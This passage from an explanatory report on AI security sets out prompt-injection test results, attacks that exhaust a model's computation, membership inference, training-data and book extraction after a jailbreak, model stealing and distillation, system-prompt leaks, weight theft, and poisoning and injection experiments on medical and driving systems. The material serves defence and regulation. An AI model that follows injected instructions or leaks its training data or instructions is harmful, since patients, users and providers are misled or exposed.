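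The hospital could apply this rule fairly easily. While the language model reads a referral note, ordinary software can restrict it to that patient's earlier reports and the guidelines, and give it no way to send messages or edit records. The image score alone sets the order of the worklist. The software could also accept only explanations from a fixed list of findings. A planted sentence could then not leak another patient's report or move an X-ray in the queue, however it was worded, but it could still make the model pick the wrong finding from the list.

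The same restrictions would severely limit an assistant whose job is to read emails and act on them, so providers of such products have to rely more on training and filters. Logs also help, because attackers usually need several tries to refine an injection. David C therefore suggests treating failed tool calls as a possible early sign of an attack.

### What the tests of 2026 found

Anthropic's September 2026 system card gives unusually detailed figures on how often such attacks succeed. The security company Gray Swan built one of the tests with the UK's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several model developers. The test contains 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks from public competitions, chosen because they worked on several models. Against Claude Fable 5.1, a single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of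 the time.

On the same test, the best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others had rates between 24% and 53%. The comparison leaves out models that the competitors had targeted, because attacks tailored to a model would make it look worse.

A fixed collection of attacks can still make a model look more secure than it is, as the other tests of Fable 5.1 in the system card show. In the table, "extra safeguards" means the classifiers that check for injected instructions. For browsing, it also includes the classifier that checks actions.

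| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Attacks | Successful attempts without extra safeguards | Successful attempts with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's collection | Fixed, from competitions | 0.1% | Not reported |
| Programming, older attacker | Optimised on the same 40 scenarios | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Programming, stronger attacker | Optimised for longer on the same 40 scenarios | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | Optimised on the same 14 scenarios | 0.07% | 0.07% |
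| Browsing the web | Created against an older model, then reused | 2.64% | 0% |

The attacker in the programming tests is Shade, an automated system that learns from its failures and had 200 attempts at each scenario. Anthropic describes these conditions as very generous to the attacker, since real attackers do not know the exact system they face and risk detection with every attempt. The 56.87% is therefore not a forecast for everyday use. But someone who can buy the same product and practise at home has much of Shade's advantage.

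The filters cut the stronger attacker's success rate per attempt by more than three quarters, but the attacker still eventually succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without the filters. For a provider whose system could do serious damage after one successful injection, the number of scenarios in which the attacker eventually succeeds matters more than the success rate per attempt.

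Another safeguard seems to have weakened this one. When a classifier flags a request as dangerous hacking, Anthropic's products pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. About 64% of the requests in the stronger programming test went to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack came through its answers. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself without a failure. That does not prove that Fable 5.1 would resist all the attacks, because the ones most like hacking never reached it. Testing the newest model alone would still have been misleading, because the weak point was in the system around it.

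Results for one kind of task do little to predict results for another. In July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Against the stronger programming attacker in September, Opus 5 failed at least once in each of the 40 scenarios, even with the filters on. The reverse happened with Claude Opus 4.6. According to VentureBeat, the model's February system card reported no successful attacks in a programming test, but when the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, attacks succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

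Repeated attempts make an attack more likely to succeed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes an earlier Gray Swan test in which one strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, rising to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rate after 100 would be 1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. The lower figure suggests that some situations were much harder to attack than others. An average over all of them would hide the weak ones, where an attacker would concentrate.

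OpenAI also publishes test results for prompt injection, most recently in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update of 7 October. Cross reports that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for robustness to direct injection and 97.13% for indirect injection. If the second score is the share of attacks that failed, about one in 35 succeeded. The two companies' figures are not comparable, because they come from different tests. GPT-6 Sol's lower score is for indirect injection, which matters more to the hospital because its model mostly reads text written by other people.

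### Inputs that exhaust the machine

A crafted input can also do damage without producing a wrong answer. The sponge examples mentioned earlier attack availability by making a system use far more time or energy than usual on one request.

Language models are especially exposed because their workload depends on the input. They write one token at a time, so a note that makes the answer ten times as long also makes it take roughly ten times as long to write. In the usual design, the model also compares each token with the others in the text, so doubling the length of a note requires about four times as many comparisons. An agent can waste even more computation if a document leads it to call the same tool repeatedly. The ranking model is less exposed because it resizes every X-ray to the same dimensions and does about the same number of calculations on each.

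A small share of such inputs can have a large effect. Suppose the hospital's server needs two seconds to write an explanation and handles one request at a time, so it can write 30 a minute. If 1% of the notes are crafted to take 200 seconds each, the average rises to

0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 200 ≈ 4 seconds

and the server can write only about 15 a minute. A conventional flood of requests would have to double the traffic to have the same effect, and would be much easier to notice.

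Ordinary software can prevent most of this. The vendor can limit the length of notes and answers, the time spent on each request and the number of times an agent may call its tools. With a ten-second limit per request, the crafted notes in the example would raise the average only to 2.08 seconds. The limits have to leave room for genuine cases, because the patients with the longest notes are often the sickest. When a request reaches a limit, the software should place the X-ray on the worklist without an explanation and flag that the explanation is missing, so that a slow language model never delays the ranking.

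Such an attack is hard to place in Article 15(5)'s list, because the model may answer correctly but too late. Nolte and colleagues nevertheless count denial-of-service attacks, which make a system unavailable, among the threats that the article addresses. The first sentence of Article 15(5) supports their reading, because it requires resilience against attempts to alter a system's performance as well as its outputs.

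## What can an attacker learn or steal from a model?

Unlike a wrong or late answer, a confidentiality attack usually gives the hospital nothing to notice, because the system keeps ranking X-rays correctly while information gets out. CEN and CENELEC note that such attacks exploit "observable system outputs, responses, or interfaces", so an attacker may need only an ordinary account.

The answers a model is allowed to give can reveal secrets because they depend on its training data. If the model would have answered a question differently had it been trained without one patient's X-ray, its answer reveals a little about whether that X-ray was in the data.

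### Was this patient's X-ray in the training data?

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record, such as an X-ray perhaps taken from a leaked email, tries to find out whether the vendor trained the model on it. The answer can suggest a diagnosis, as in the earlier tuberculosis clinic example, but Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* that this knowledge may be harmless if the training data came from the general population.

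A high score alone proves little, since some X-rays are easy for any model. The attacker therefore trains "reference models", some with the X-ray in their training data and some without it, and compares how the two groups score it. If the vendor's model gives the X-ray r a score of s, the likelihood ratio is

Λ = p(s | trained with r) / p(s | trained without r)

Suppose the raw scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups, around an average of 3 with the X-ray and 2 without it. If the vendor's model gives 3.2, then Λ is e²·⁸, or about 16, which means the score is about 16 times as likely if the vendor used the X-ray. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) explains that, by the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard theorem of statistics, no other test based on the score finds more members at the same rate of false alarms.

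A ratio of 16 is still weak evidence if few candidates were in the data. If one in 100 was, it raises the probability that this patient was in the data to only about 14%.

For the same reason, researchers measure success at a low false-positive rate, which is the share of non-members that the attack wrongly flags. Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 people, of whom 100 were in the training data. An attack that finds 60% of members with 10% false positives flags 60 members and 990 others, so almost everyone it flags is a non-member. An attack that finds 10% of members with 0.1% false positives flags ten members and about ten others, so a patient it flags is much more likely to have been in the training data.

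Many papers also report the AUC, the probability that the attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5. Because the AUC is an average, it can be close to 0.5 even when the attack identifies a few patients almost every time.

### Strong attacks on X-ray models, weak ones on large language models

Knolle and colleagues trained 200 models on random subsets of each of seven medical datasets and measured the risk for every patient. On average, the attack was close to guessing, but in each dataset it was highly successful against a small group of patients. For skin images, the share of patients against whom the attack reached an AUC of at least 0.95 rose from zero with the smallest model to one in ten with a much larger one.

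They also attacked two openly available chest X-ray models, using a single downloaded reference model, and reached AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. The members and non-members came from different hospitals' collections, which may have affected these figures, though a real attacker might face the same mixture. The attacker would need to query the target only once per X-ray.

The vendor's training choices strongly affect how much a model leaks. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) kept an existing X-ray model fixed and trained different final stages on top of it. The attack had an AUC of 0.694 against a simple linear stage and 0.907 against a small neural network, although the two diagnosed equally well. At a 0.1% false positive rate, it identified 2.9% and 12.4% of members, respectively. These audits used many closely matched models that an outsider would struggle to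 obtain, so they measure the vendor's exposure better than they predict the success of a real attack. They suggest that the vendor could reduce the leak with almost no loss of accuracy.

Membership inference is harder against large language models, because they are typically trained on each document only once or a few times among billions. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 reference models with up to a billion weights to run the likelihood-ratio attack properly. The attack's AUC stayed below 0.7 under normal training conditions. When they trained one model with two passes over half the data instead of one pass over all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744.

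Tests have often overstated how well attacks that need less computation work. A popular benchmark called WikiMIA used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after 2023 as non-members. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) recount in *CheckMIABench* that a word-counting program found 94.7% of the members at a 5% false positive rate without using the language model, because it was detecting the age of the articles. On a cleaner test, which compared text from before and after a fixed point in a model's training, none of six published attacks did significantly better than chance on models with up to 2.8 billion weights.

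*Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) reports a contrary result. The attack uses only a model's written answers, and it identified an average of 42% of members at a 5% false positive rate across GPT-5-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku, though only 22.1% for Claude. The test used 120 members and 120 non-members from the newer WikiMIA-25 benchmark. If that benchmark also separates the two groups by date, some of the success may again come from the age of the text. A 5% false positive rate is also high for an attacker searching a large population.

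Fine-tuned models are more exposed to membership inference than pre-trained ones, because the fine-tuning dataset is small and the model is trained on it several times. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, compared a fine-tuned model's word probabilities with those of the original model to identify examples used in fine-tuning. On one dataset, after ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, they identified 82.6% of these examples while wrongly flagging 1% of the examples that weren't used. After fine-tuning with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones, they identified only 1.5%. For Llama-2, with 7 billion weights, the figures were 99.0% and 17.6%. The weak results of attacks on pre-trained models are therefore little reassurance for a vendor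 that fine-tunes on patients' records.

Evidence from health records is also mixed. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) found no statistically significant difference between members and non-members in one model's scores. This is reassuring about the average patient, but Knolle and colleagues' results show why it does not rule out a risk to some individuals.

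### A limit that no attack can exceed

Differential privacy gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the attack. During training, the vendor caps the size of each record's gradient, so that no single X-ray can pull the weights very far, and adds random noise to the total. Training then produces a random model, and the definition restricts how much the odds can depend on one record. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and for any set S of possible results,

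P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A small ε means strong protection. The number δ allows the guarantee to fail slightly, and vendors usually set it below one divided by the number of records.

The limit on membership inference follows in one step. Let D contain the patient's X-ray and D′ be the same data without it, and let S be all the models for which the attacker would say "member". The left-hand probability is then the true-positive rate, and the probability on the right is the false-positive rate:

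true positives ≤ e^ε · false positives + δ

With ε = 1, a negligible δ and a 1% false-positive rate, an attacker can find at most 2.7% of members. With ε = 8 and the same false-positive rate, e^ε is about 2,981 and the formula gives a limit of 2,981%, which doesn't restrict the attacker because no rate can exceed 100%. The limit drops below 100% only when the false-positive rate is below about 0.03%.

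The limit applies even to an attacker who has the weights and unlimited computing power, but it covers only one record. For a patient with three X-rays, ε = 1 per record becomes ε = 3, and the limit at 1% false positives rises to about 20%. Knolle and colleagues found that attack success fell as they strengthened the protection, but at ε = 1 it still exceeded the single-record limit for some patients with several records. The vendor can avoid the problem by calculating ε per patient, though a small ε still reduces accuracy somewhat.

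### Reconstructing an input

In model inversion, the attacker doesn't have the record and tries to reconstruct it. The method resembles the search for an adversarial example. The attacker starts with a blank or random image and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the model's score for a chosen answer:

x ← x + η · ∇ₓf(x)

The result of inversion depends on what the model's output represents. In 2015, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart inverted face-recognition models, in which each possible output was one person, and obtained recognisable faces. The hospital's ranking model outputs only an urgency score, which it learned from thousands of patients, so inverting it would probably produce a blurred mixture of features associated with urgency that resembles no particular person.

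Reconstruction is more dangerous if an attacker can watch the weights change during training, for instance when several hospitals train a model jointly and exchange updates. A single update may depend on only a handful of images. Differential privacy helps even with a large ε. In medical imaging, researchers have used it to train accurate models that resisted reconstruction, with values of ε too large to limit membership inference.

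### Text that a model can reproduce

A language model can sometimes output its training text word for word. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this in their 2021 paper *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. They generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, selected 1,800 passages they suspected were memorized, and confirmed that about 600 came from the training data. Some contained real people's names, phone numbers and email addresses.

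Later work extracted far more text. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to recover eleven copyrighted books from four commercial models. In single runs on the first *Harry Potter* novel, they recovered 95.8% of the text nearly verbatim from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Claude and GPT-4.1 produced the text only after a jailbreak. Most experiments recovered 10% of a book or less, and the models date from early 2025. A famous novel also appears on the web many times, whereas a patient's letter might appear in a training set only once.

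A model can memorise a text without anyone being able to extract it. Output that matches a text does not always prove memorisation, because a good language model can guess common phrases. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave a model with 32 billion weights the beginnings of Wikipedia passages. The model reproduced the next ten tokens 24% as often for passages it had never trained on as for passages in its training data. They therefore recommend comparing any result with results on similar text that the model cannot have seen.

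Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026), Cooper criticises a study that reported recovering up to 85–90% of some books, because the study counted matches of only five words and its prompts contained detailed summaries of the passages. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, some of hundreds of words, were genuine.

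The 50-token rule sets a standard of proof, but a much shorter text can do harm. If a model fine-tuned on referral notes correctly completed "Anna Berg" with "HIV positive", those four words would disclose the patient's diagnosis.

Hayes and colleagues also found that extraction and membership inference can measure different things. Of the 1,000 texts that their attack most strongly flagged as members of the training data, 713 were members. Yet even the most exposed of those 713 would have taken over 230,000 attempts to extract with 90% confidence. A provider that tests for only one kind of leak could easily miss the other.

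### Copying a model through its answers

The model itself is also a secret that its answers can give away. A linear model with 1,000 weights and a constant has 1,001 unknown numbers. Each query with an exact score gives one equation:

s = w₁x₁ + … + w₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀ + b

So 1,001 suitably chosen queries are enough to calculate the whole model. The last layer of a deep network is nearly as simple, although the full network is not. In a language model, this layer multiplies a list of d internal numbers by a matrix W to produce a raw score for every possible next token, of which there are often 50,000 or more. Whatever the prompt, the list of scores is a weighted sum of the same d columns of W.

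Carlini, Paleka and colleagues exploited this in 2024, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. They reconstructed full lists of scores from the partial information about token probabilities that OpenAI's interface then provided, and counted how many of the lists were independent, which revealed d. For less than $20, they also recovered W, the last layer, from two of OpenAI's smaller models, Ada and Babbage, up to a change of coordinates. OpenAI and Google then restricted their interfaces. The attack did not recover the many layers below, so it fell far short of copying a model.

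An attacker can imitate a model without having its exact weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's answers until it behaves similarly. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls this a legitimate and widely used method, and says companies routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model in violation of its terms of service.

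In that February statement, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is fewer than 700 per account on average, so a limit on each account would not have stopped them. In June, it accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses, as Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*.

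*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published in the Chinese state-run Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of the research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He called distillation a common technique and the accusations an attempt to hold back Chinese competitors. Alibaba had not responded to the newspaper when it published the article. Distillation is common, as Anthropic concedes, but that doesn't answer the allegation about fraudulent accounts.

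More accusations followed in the autumn. On 8 September, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*). China threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models (Martindale, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, 2026). At the end of the month, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distilling models (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

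Much of the published evidence comes from the accusing companies, which have an obvious commercial interest and control the logs. EconoTimes notes that the figures don't show how widespread the practice is in China. A count of exchanges also doesn't show how much a competitor's model improved. Preventing the practice is hard because a copier needs only ordinary answers. Martindale adds that blocking suspicious accounts does little against someone who buys recorded conversations from third parties.

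### Hidden instructions

A system prompt is easier to extract than weights because the model processes it as text with every request. The model can repeat, summarise or translate it like any other text it is given. Developers can train the model to refuse to reveal it and can block answers that quote it, but a filter that looks for exact wording will miss a paraphrase.

In February 2023, days after Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot, a student got it to reveal its instructions, including its internal name, "Sydney". Microsoft confirmed that the instructions were genuine. Such confirmation matters because a language model can also generate plausible but false instructions.

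Leaking a system prompt may do little harm. Anthropic, for example, publishes the system prompts of its Claude apps. For the hospital's vendor, the main danger is that an attacker who knows the exact instructions can write a better injection. If the software accepts only explanations from a fixed list of findings, as suggested earlier, this also prevents the leak, because the output cannot contain the prompt.

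### Why nobody can recall stolen weights

An attacker who copies the weights file gets the whole model. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. A one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer it in about 19 minutes.

A stolen model keeps working on any sufficiently powerful computer, and its owner cannot disable it the way a hospital can disable a stolen password by changing it. In early 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its language model LLaMA, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people who had already downloaded the files could keep using and sharing them.

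Theft also removes every safeguard that depends on the owner running the model. The owner can't see the thief's requests, suspend an account, limit the number of queries or filter the answers. The thief can fine-tune the model until it stops refusing dangerous requests, and can use its exact gradients to search for adversarial examples or traces of training data. Of the protections in this section, only differential privacy still holds, because the owner applied it before the theft.

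Nolte and colleagues include the theft of model weights among the threats that Article 15(5) addresses. But if the thief breaks into a server, the weakness is a conventional one and falls outside the draft standard. A model could therefore pass all the draft's confidentiality tests even if its weights were stored on a badly protected disk.

### What Article 55 adds for the most capable models

The Act protects the weights of some models more directly. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes to include any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers of these models must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Recital 115 mentions accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and model theft, and suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and datasets. The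 hospital's X-ray model is too narrow to fall under Article 55, but a model that a vendor builds on might.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns this duty into specific commitments. Signing is voluntary. A signatory must first name the attackers that its security should withstand, including at least outsiders who do not work for a state and the company's own insiders. It then has to choose measures that meet this goal, or show that alternatives work equally well. For weights that it has not released, the measures include:

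- a register of every device and location that stores them;
- encryption in storage and during transfer;
- access only for the people and software that need it;
- limits on how fast data can leave through interfaces that have access to the weights;
- independent reviews of whether the protection works.

Limiting outgoing data gives the company far more time to notice the copying, because the file is so large. If an interface could send only one megabyte per second, copying 140 gigabytes would take almost 39 hours instead of 19 minutes.

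The security commitment ends once the provider publishes the weights or securely deletes them. It also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. This makes sense for the risk to the public, since stealing such a model gives a criminal little new, but it does not account for what a particular model learned from private data. A weaker model fine-tuned on patients' letters could still expose those patients if someone stole it. Its protection would depend on Article 15, where that applies, and on data protection law.

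## How does an attack lead to physical harm or harm to health?

A wrong score from the ranking model harms a patient only if it changes what a doctor does and the patient's condition cannot tolerate the change. Stealing a copy of the model does not injure anyone by itself.

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *AI Risk Management* (2026) describes this path in four terms: hazard, risk scenario, hazardous situation and harm. In the hospital, the hazard could be a score that an attacker can lower. The risk scenario is the series of events that puts an urgent X-ray near the bottom of the list. The hazardous situation is a patient with a collapsed lung waiting too long, and the harm is the delay's effect on their health. The draft covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, not risks to the organisation.

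### What each step needs

| Step | Condition | What can break the chain |
|---|---|---|
| From compromised asset to altered output | The attacker's change survives everything the system does to the data, such as resizing an image | Access controls, adversarial training, checks on incoming files |
| From altered output to decision or machine action | A person or machine relies on the output, and no other evidence overrides it | A second opinion, a limit on waiting time, limits on what the system may do alone |
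| From decision or action to injury | Someone is exposed to the error for longer than they can tolerate | A doctor at the bedside, an emergency brake, a driver who takes over |

The chance that one attempt causes an injury is the product of the three steps:

P(injury) = P(altered output) × P(reliance, given the altered output) × P(injury, given reliance)

If the three factors are given invented values of 50%, 40% and 10%, multiplying them gives 2%. Halving any one of them halves the result, so a hospital can lower the risk without improving the model. When a machine acts on its own, people have fewer chances to stop an error before it causes harm. If a car brakes a fraction of a second after its camera detects an obstacle, nobody has time to check whether the obstacle is real, and the second factor is close to 100%.

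### A missed collapsed lung

*Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* (Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues, 2020) simulated a ranking system much like the hospital's. The simulation covered about a million X-rays and used the pace of work and mix of diseases from a university hospital in Hamburg. The table shows how many minutes a report took.

| X-ray and order of work | Average | Longest |
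|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, in order of arrival | 80.1 | 890 |
| Collapsed lung, ranked by AI | 35.6 | 1,178 |
| Collapsed lung, ranked by AI with a limit on waiting time | 38.5 | 979 |
| Nothing abnormal, ranked by AI | 113.9 | 2,093 |

The ranking more than halved the average wait for X-rays showing a collapsed lung but lengthened the longest wait. Even without an attacker, the software overlooked 18% of collapsed lungs at this setting, and some of those X-rays went to the end of the list.

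If someone alters an X-ray so that the model classifies it as normal, the patient would wait about as long as healthy patients do, 114 minutes on average instead of 36, and longer than if the hospital had no AI. Many patients with a small collapsed lung would tolerate that delay, but it could be fatal in a tension pneumothorax, where trapped air presses on the heart and the other lung.

Even then, a nurse may notice that the patient is struggling to breathe, and a doctor can treat a tension pneumothorax without waiting for a radiologist. A patient who has gone home after the X-ray has no staff nearby to do this. The limit on waiting time helps such a patient, because it moves any X-ray to the front once it has waited too long, whatever its score. An attacker cannot switch the limit off by altering the image, but could do so with access to change the system's configuration.

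An attacker can also choose which patients to harm. In the Hamburg sample, 3.8% of X-rays showed a collapsed lung, so if random errors pushed 100 X-rays down the list, about four would belong to such patients. An attacker who can see the images can pick 100 that all show a collapsed lung, endangering 26 times as many of these patients with the same number of errors. A low rate of harm from accidental errors is therefore weak evidence that attacks would do little harm.

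### When the system goes down

If an attack only stops the ranking and the worklist returns to order of arrival, the average wait for a patient with a collapsed lung rises from 36 minutes to 80. Each patient loses less time than the victim of an altered X-ray, but the outage affects everyone. The delay is far worse if the failure also cuts the link between the scanner and the radiologists, because no X-ray reaches them until someone restores the link or carries the images over by hand.

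A delay of minutes matters only if the rest of the treatment is fast. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested AI ranking on 93,326 chest X-rays requested by family doctors in England. They switched the ranking on or off at random each day. With the ranking on, the median time to a report fell from 47 hours to 34. The median time to a CT scan was 53 days either way, and the time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with the ranking and 46 without, a difference that could easily be chance. For these patients, losing the ranking for a day would probably do no measurable harm.

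An outage is much more serious when a hospital has come to depend on AI to detect emergencies. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* describes a hospital deployment in which AI cut the median time to detect bleeding in the skull from 512 minutes to 19.

Attacks on availability can contribute to deaths. In June 2024, criminals used ransomware to attack Synnovis, a company that analyses blood samples for London hospitals. King's College Hospital's investigation listed a long wait for a blood test result among the factors that contributed to a patient's death. This was a conventional attack on ordinary computers, but an AI system that stops working can cause the same kind of delay.

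### Medical experiments

Medical experiments mostly test the first step in the chain from attack to harm. In *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber and colleagues reported a simulated poisoning of the Pile, a large public collection of training text, in which they trained language models on copies with a small part of the text replaced by medical misinformation. Replacing one million of 100 billion tokens, or 0.001%, with false claims about vaccines increased harmful content by 4.8%, and generating the false articles cost about $5. According to NYU Langone, the researchers' hospital, standard medical benchmarks did not detect the poisoned models. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* had reported in 2024 that altering 1.1% of a model's weights could plant false medical facts and leave its performance on other medical tasks intact.

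Alber and colleagues measured what the models wrote but not what doctors or patients did with it. The models were also much smaller than commercial ones.

Prompt injection has larger effects in the published tests. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) reports 594 attacks using images from 18 patients with confirmed cancer. The injected text, sometimes too faint or small for a person to notice easily, told the model to report a healthy organ. The share of cancers missed rose from 35% to 70% for Claude 3 Opus, from 17% to 57% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 22% to 89% for GPT-4o and from 41% to 92% for Reka Core. These were general-purpose models from 2024, and their error rates without an attack were already too high for diagnosis.

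Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated patients asking a chatbot for treatment advice. Malicious instructions produced an unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 conversations with three small commercial models, compared with 4 of 108 without an attack. In October 2025, they tried to make three larger models recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman. They succeeded in all five attempts against GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in four of five against Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

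The attacker in that last test could alter the patient's message before it reached the model, which requires control of something like the patient's browser. Advice to take thalidomide also needs more steps to cause injury than some of the other advice, because a doctor would still have to prescribe the drug and a pharmacist would have to supply it. Patients can get red ginseng without either, and the smaller models recommended it in all 45 conversations designed to promote it, including some with patients who were bleeding or had cancer.

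In surgery there is less time to notice a mistake. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 100 clips of operations. False text shown throughout a clip cut the accuracy of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 80% to 50%. In a separate test on ten clips with visible bleeding, text denying the bleeding cut that model's accuracy from 100% to 77% and Qwen 2.5-VL's from 100% to 42%. On clips without bleeding, text asserting it cut Qwen's accuracy from 70% to 3%. A surgeon looking at the same screen would probably see the bleeding anyway, but no surgeon took part, so the experiment did not measure how often the false output would change an operation.

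All the models in these injection experiments date from 2024 or 2025. Newer models resist injection better in some general tests, as Anthropic's figures showed, but those figures varied widely between tasks. They cannot replace testing a medical product in the setting where it will run.

### Road vehicles

Researchers have tested attacks on a vehicle's AI model alone, on a real car under controlled conditions, and on commercial systems across several cars. Eykholt and colleagues (2018) tested a sign-recognition model that was not steering or braking a car. They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and the model classified it as a speed-limit sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames recorded from a moving car.

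In two later tests, the attack changed how a car drove. In 2019, Tencent's Keen Security Lab placed three small stickers on a road surface and made a Tesla steer towards the wrong lane. Tesla replied that a driver could override the system at any time. In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee put a strip of tape on a 35 mph sign, and the camera of a 2016 Tesla read it as 85 mph. The car began to accelerate, and the tester braked. Newer versions of the camera did not misread the sign.

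Attacks that work on research models do not work reliably on cars on sale. Wang and colleagues reported at a security conference in 2025 that published attacks worked every time against one function of some commercial sign-recognition systems, but much less often than expected overall. One reason was that many cars remember a sign once they detect it. An attacker who wants to hide a stop sign from such a car has to keep it hidden during the entire approach, because the car only needs to read it correctly once. The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that doesn't exist.

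Events on public roads have been milder. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilised driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets, without touching the software. The cars were right to stop when something was wrong, but a stationary car can block an ambulance, and one that stops suddenly on a motorway can cause a collision. Engineers who design a machine to stop when it detects a problem also have to consider who might trigger a stop deliberately, and where.

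### Why two checks can fail together

Much of safety engineering assumes that parts fail at random, and adds a second part in case the first one fails. If two independent checks each miss 1% of faults, together they miss

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%

This is one fault in 10,000. The calculation is valid only if a miss by the first check makes a miss by the second no more likely. In general,

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first has missed)

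Suppose 60% of the attacks that fool the first check also fool the second. If the two checks failed independently, only 1% would. An attacker who can practise on a substitute model can also raise the share of attacks that fool the first check far above 1%.

A single cause, such as a fire or a power cut, can disable two checks at once. Engineers often allow for this by assuming that a small share of failures affects both. If each check misses 1% of faults, the pair would miss 0.01% if the checks failed independently, but about 0.06% if 5% of failures affect both. The assumed share is based on experience with accidents, so it cannot account for an attacker who searches for inputs that defeat both checks.

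Checks can overlap even without an attacker. In the English trial, 558 patients turned out to have lung cancer. The AI had rated 55 of their X-rays normal and the radiologists 86, so if the misses had been independent, both should have missed about

558 × (55/558) × (86/558) ≈ 8.5 patients

The radiologists and the AI both rated 33 X-rays normal, almost four times as many as multiplying their error rates would predict. Some tumours were probably hard for anyone to see on an X-ray, and the AI's findings may have influenced the radiologists. Either explanation is a reason not to multiply the two error rates. Patients waited a median of 177 days for a diagnosis when both had rated their X-ray normal, compared with 38 days when both had found something abnormal.

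Having a second model check the first one's answer can add almost no protection against an attack. Clusmann and colleagues had a second copy of each model look for malicious content and correct the first answer, but this did not reliably protect Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. The second copy read the same hidden text and had the same weakness. In surgical tests by Zhang and colleagues, asking a model under attack to check its own reasoning step by step raised Qwen's accuracy on bleeding from 42% to 67% but lowered GPT-o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%.

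Different sensors protect better than two copies of one model, but they can also share a weakness. Cao and colleagues (2021) designed an object whose shape hid it from a car's camera and laser scanner at the same time. In simulation, a car running an industry-grade driving system hit the object every time.

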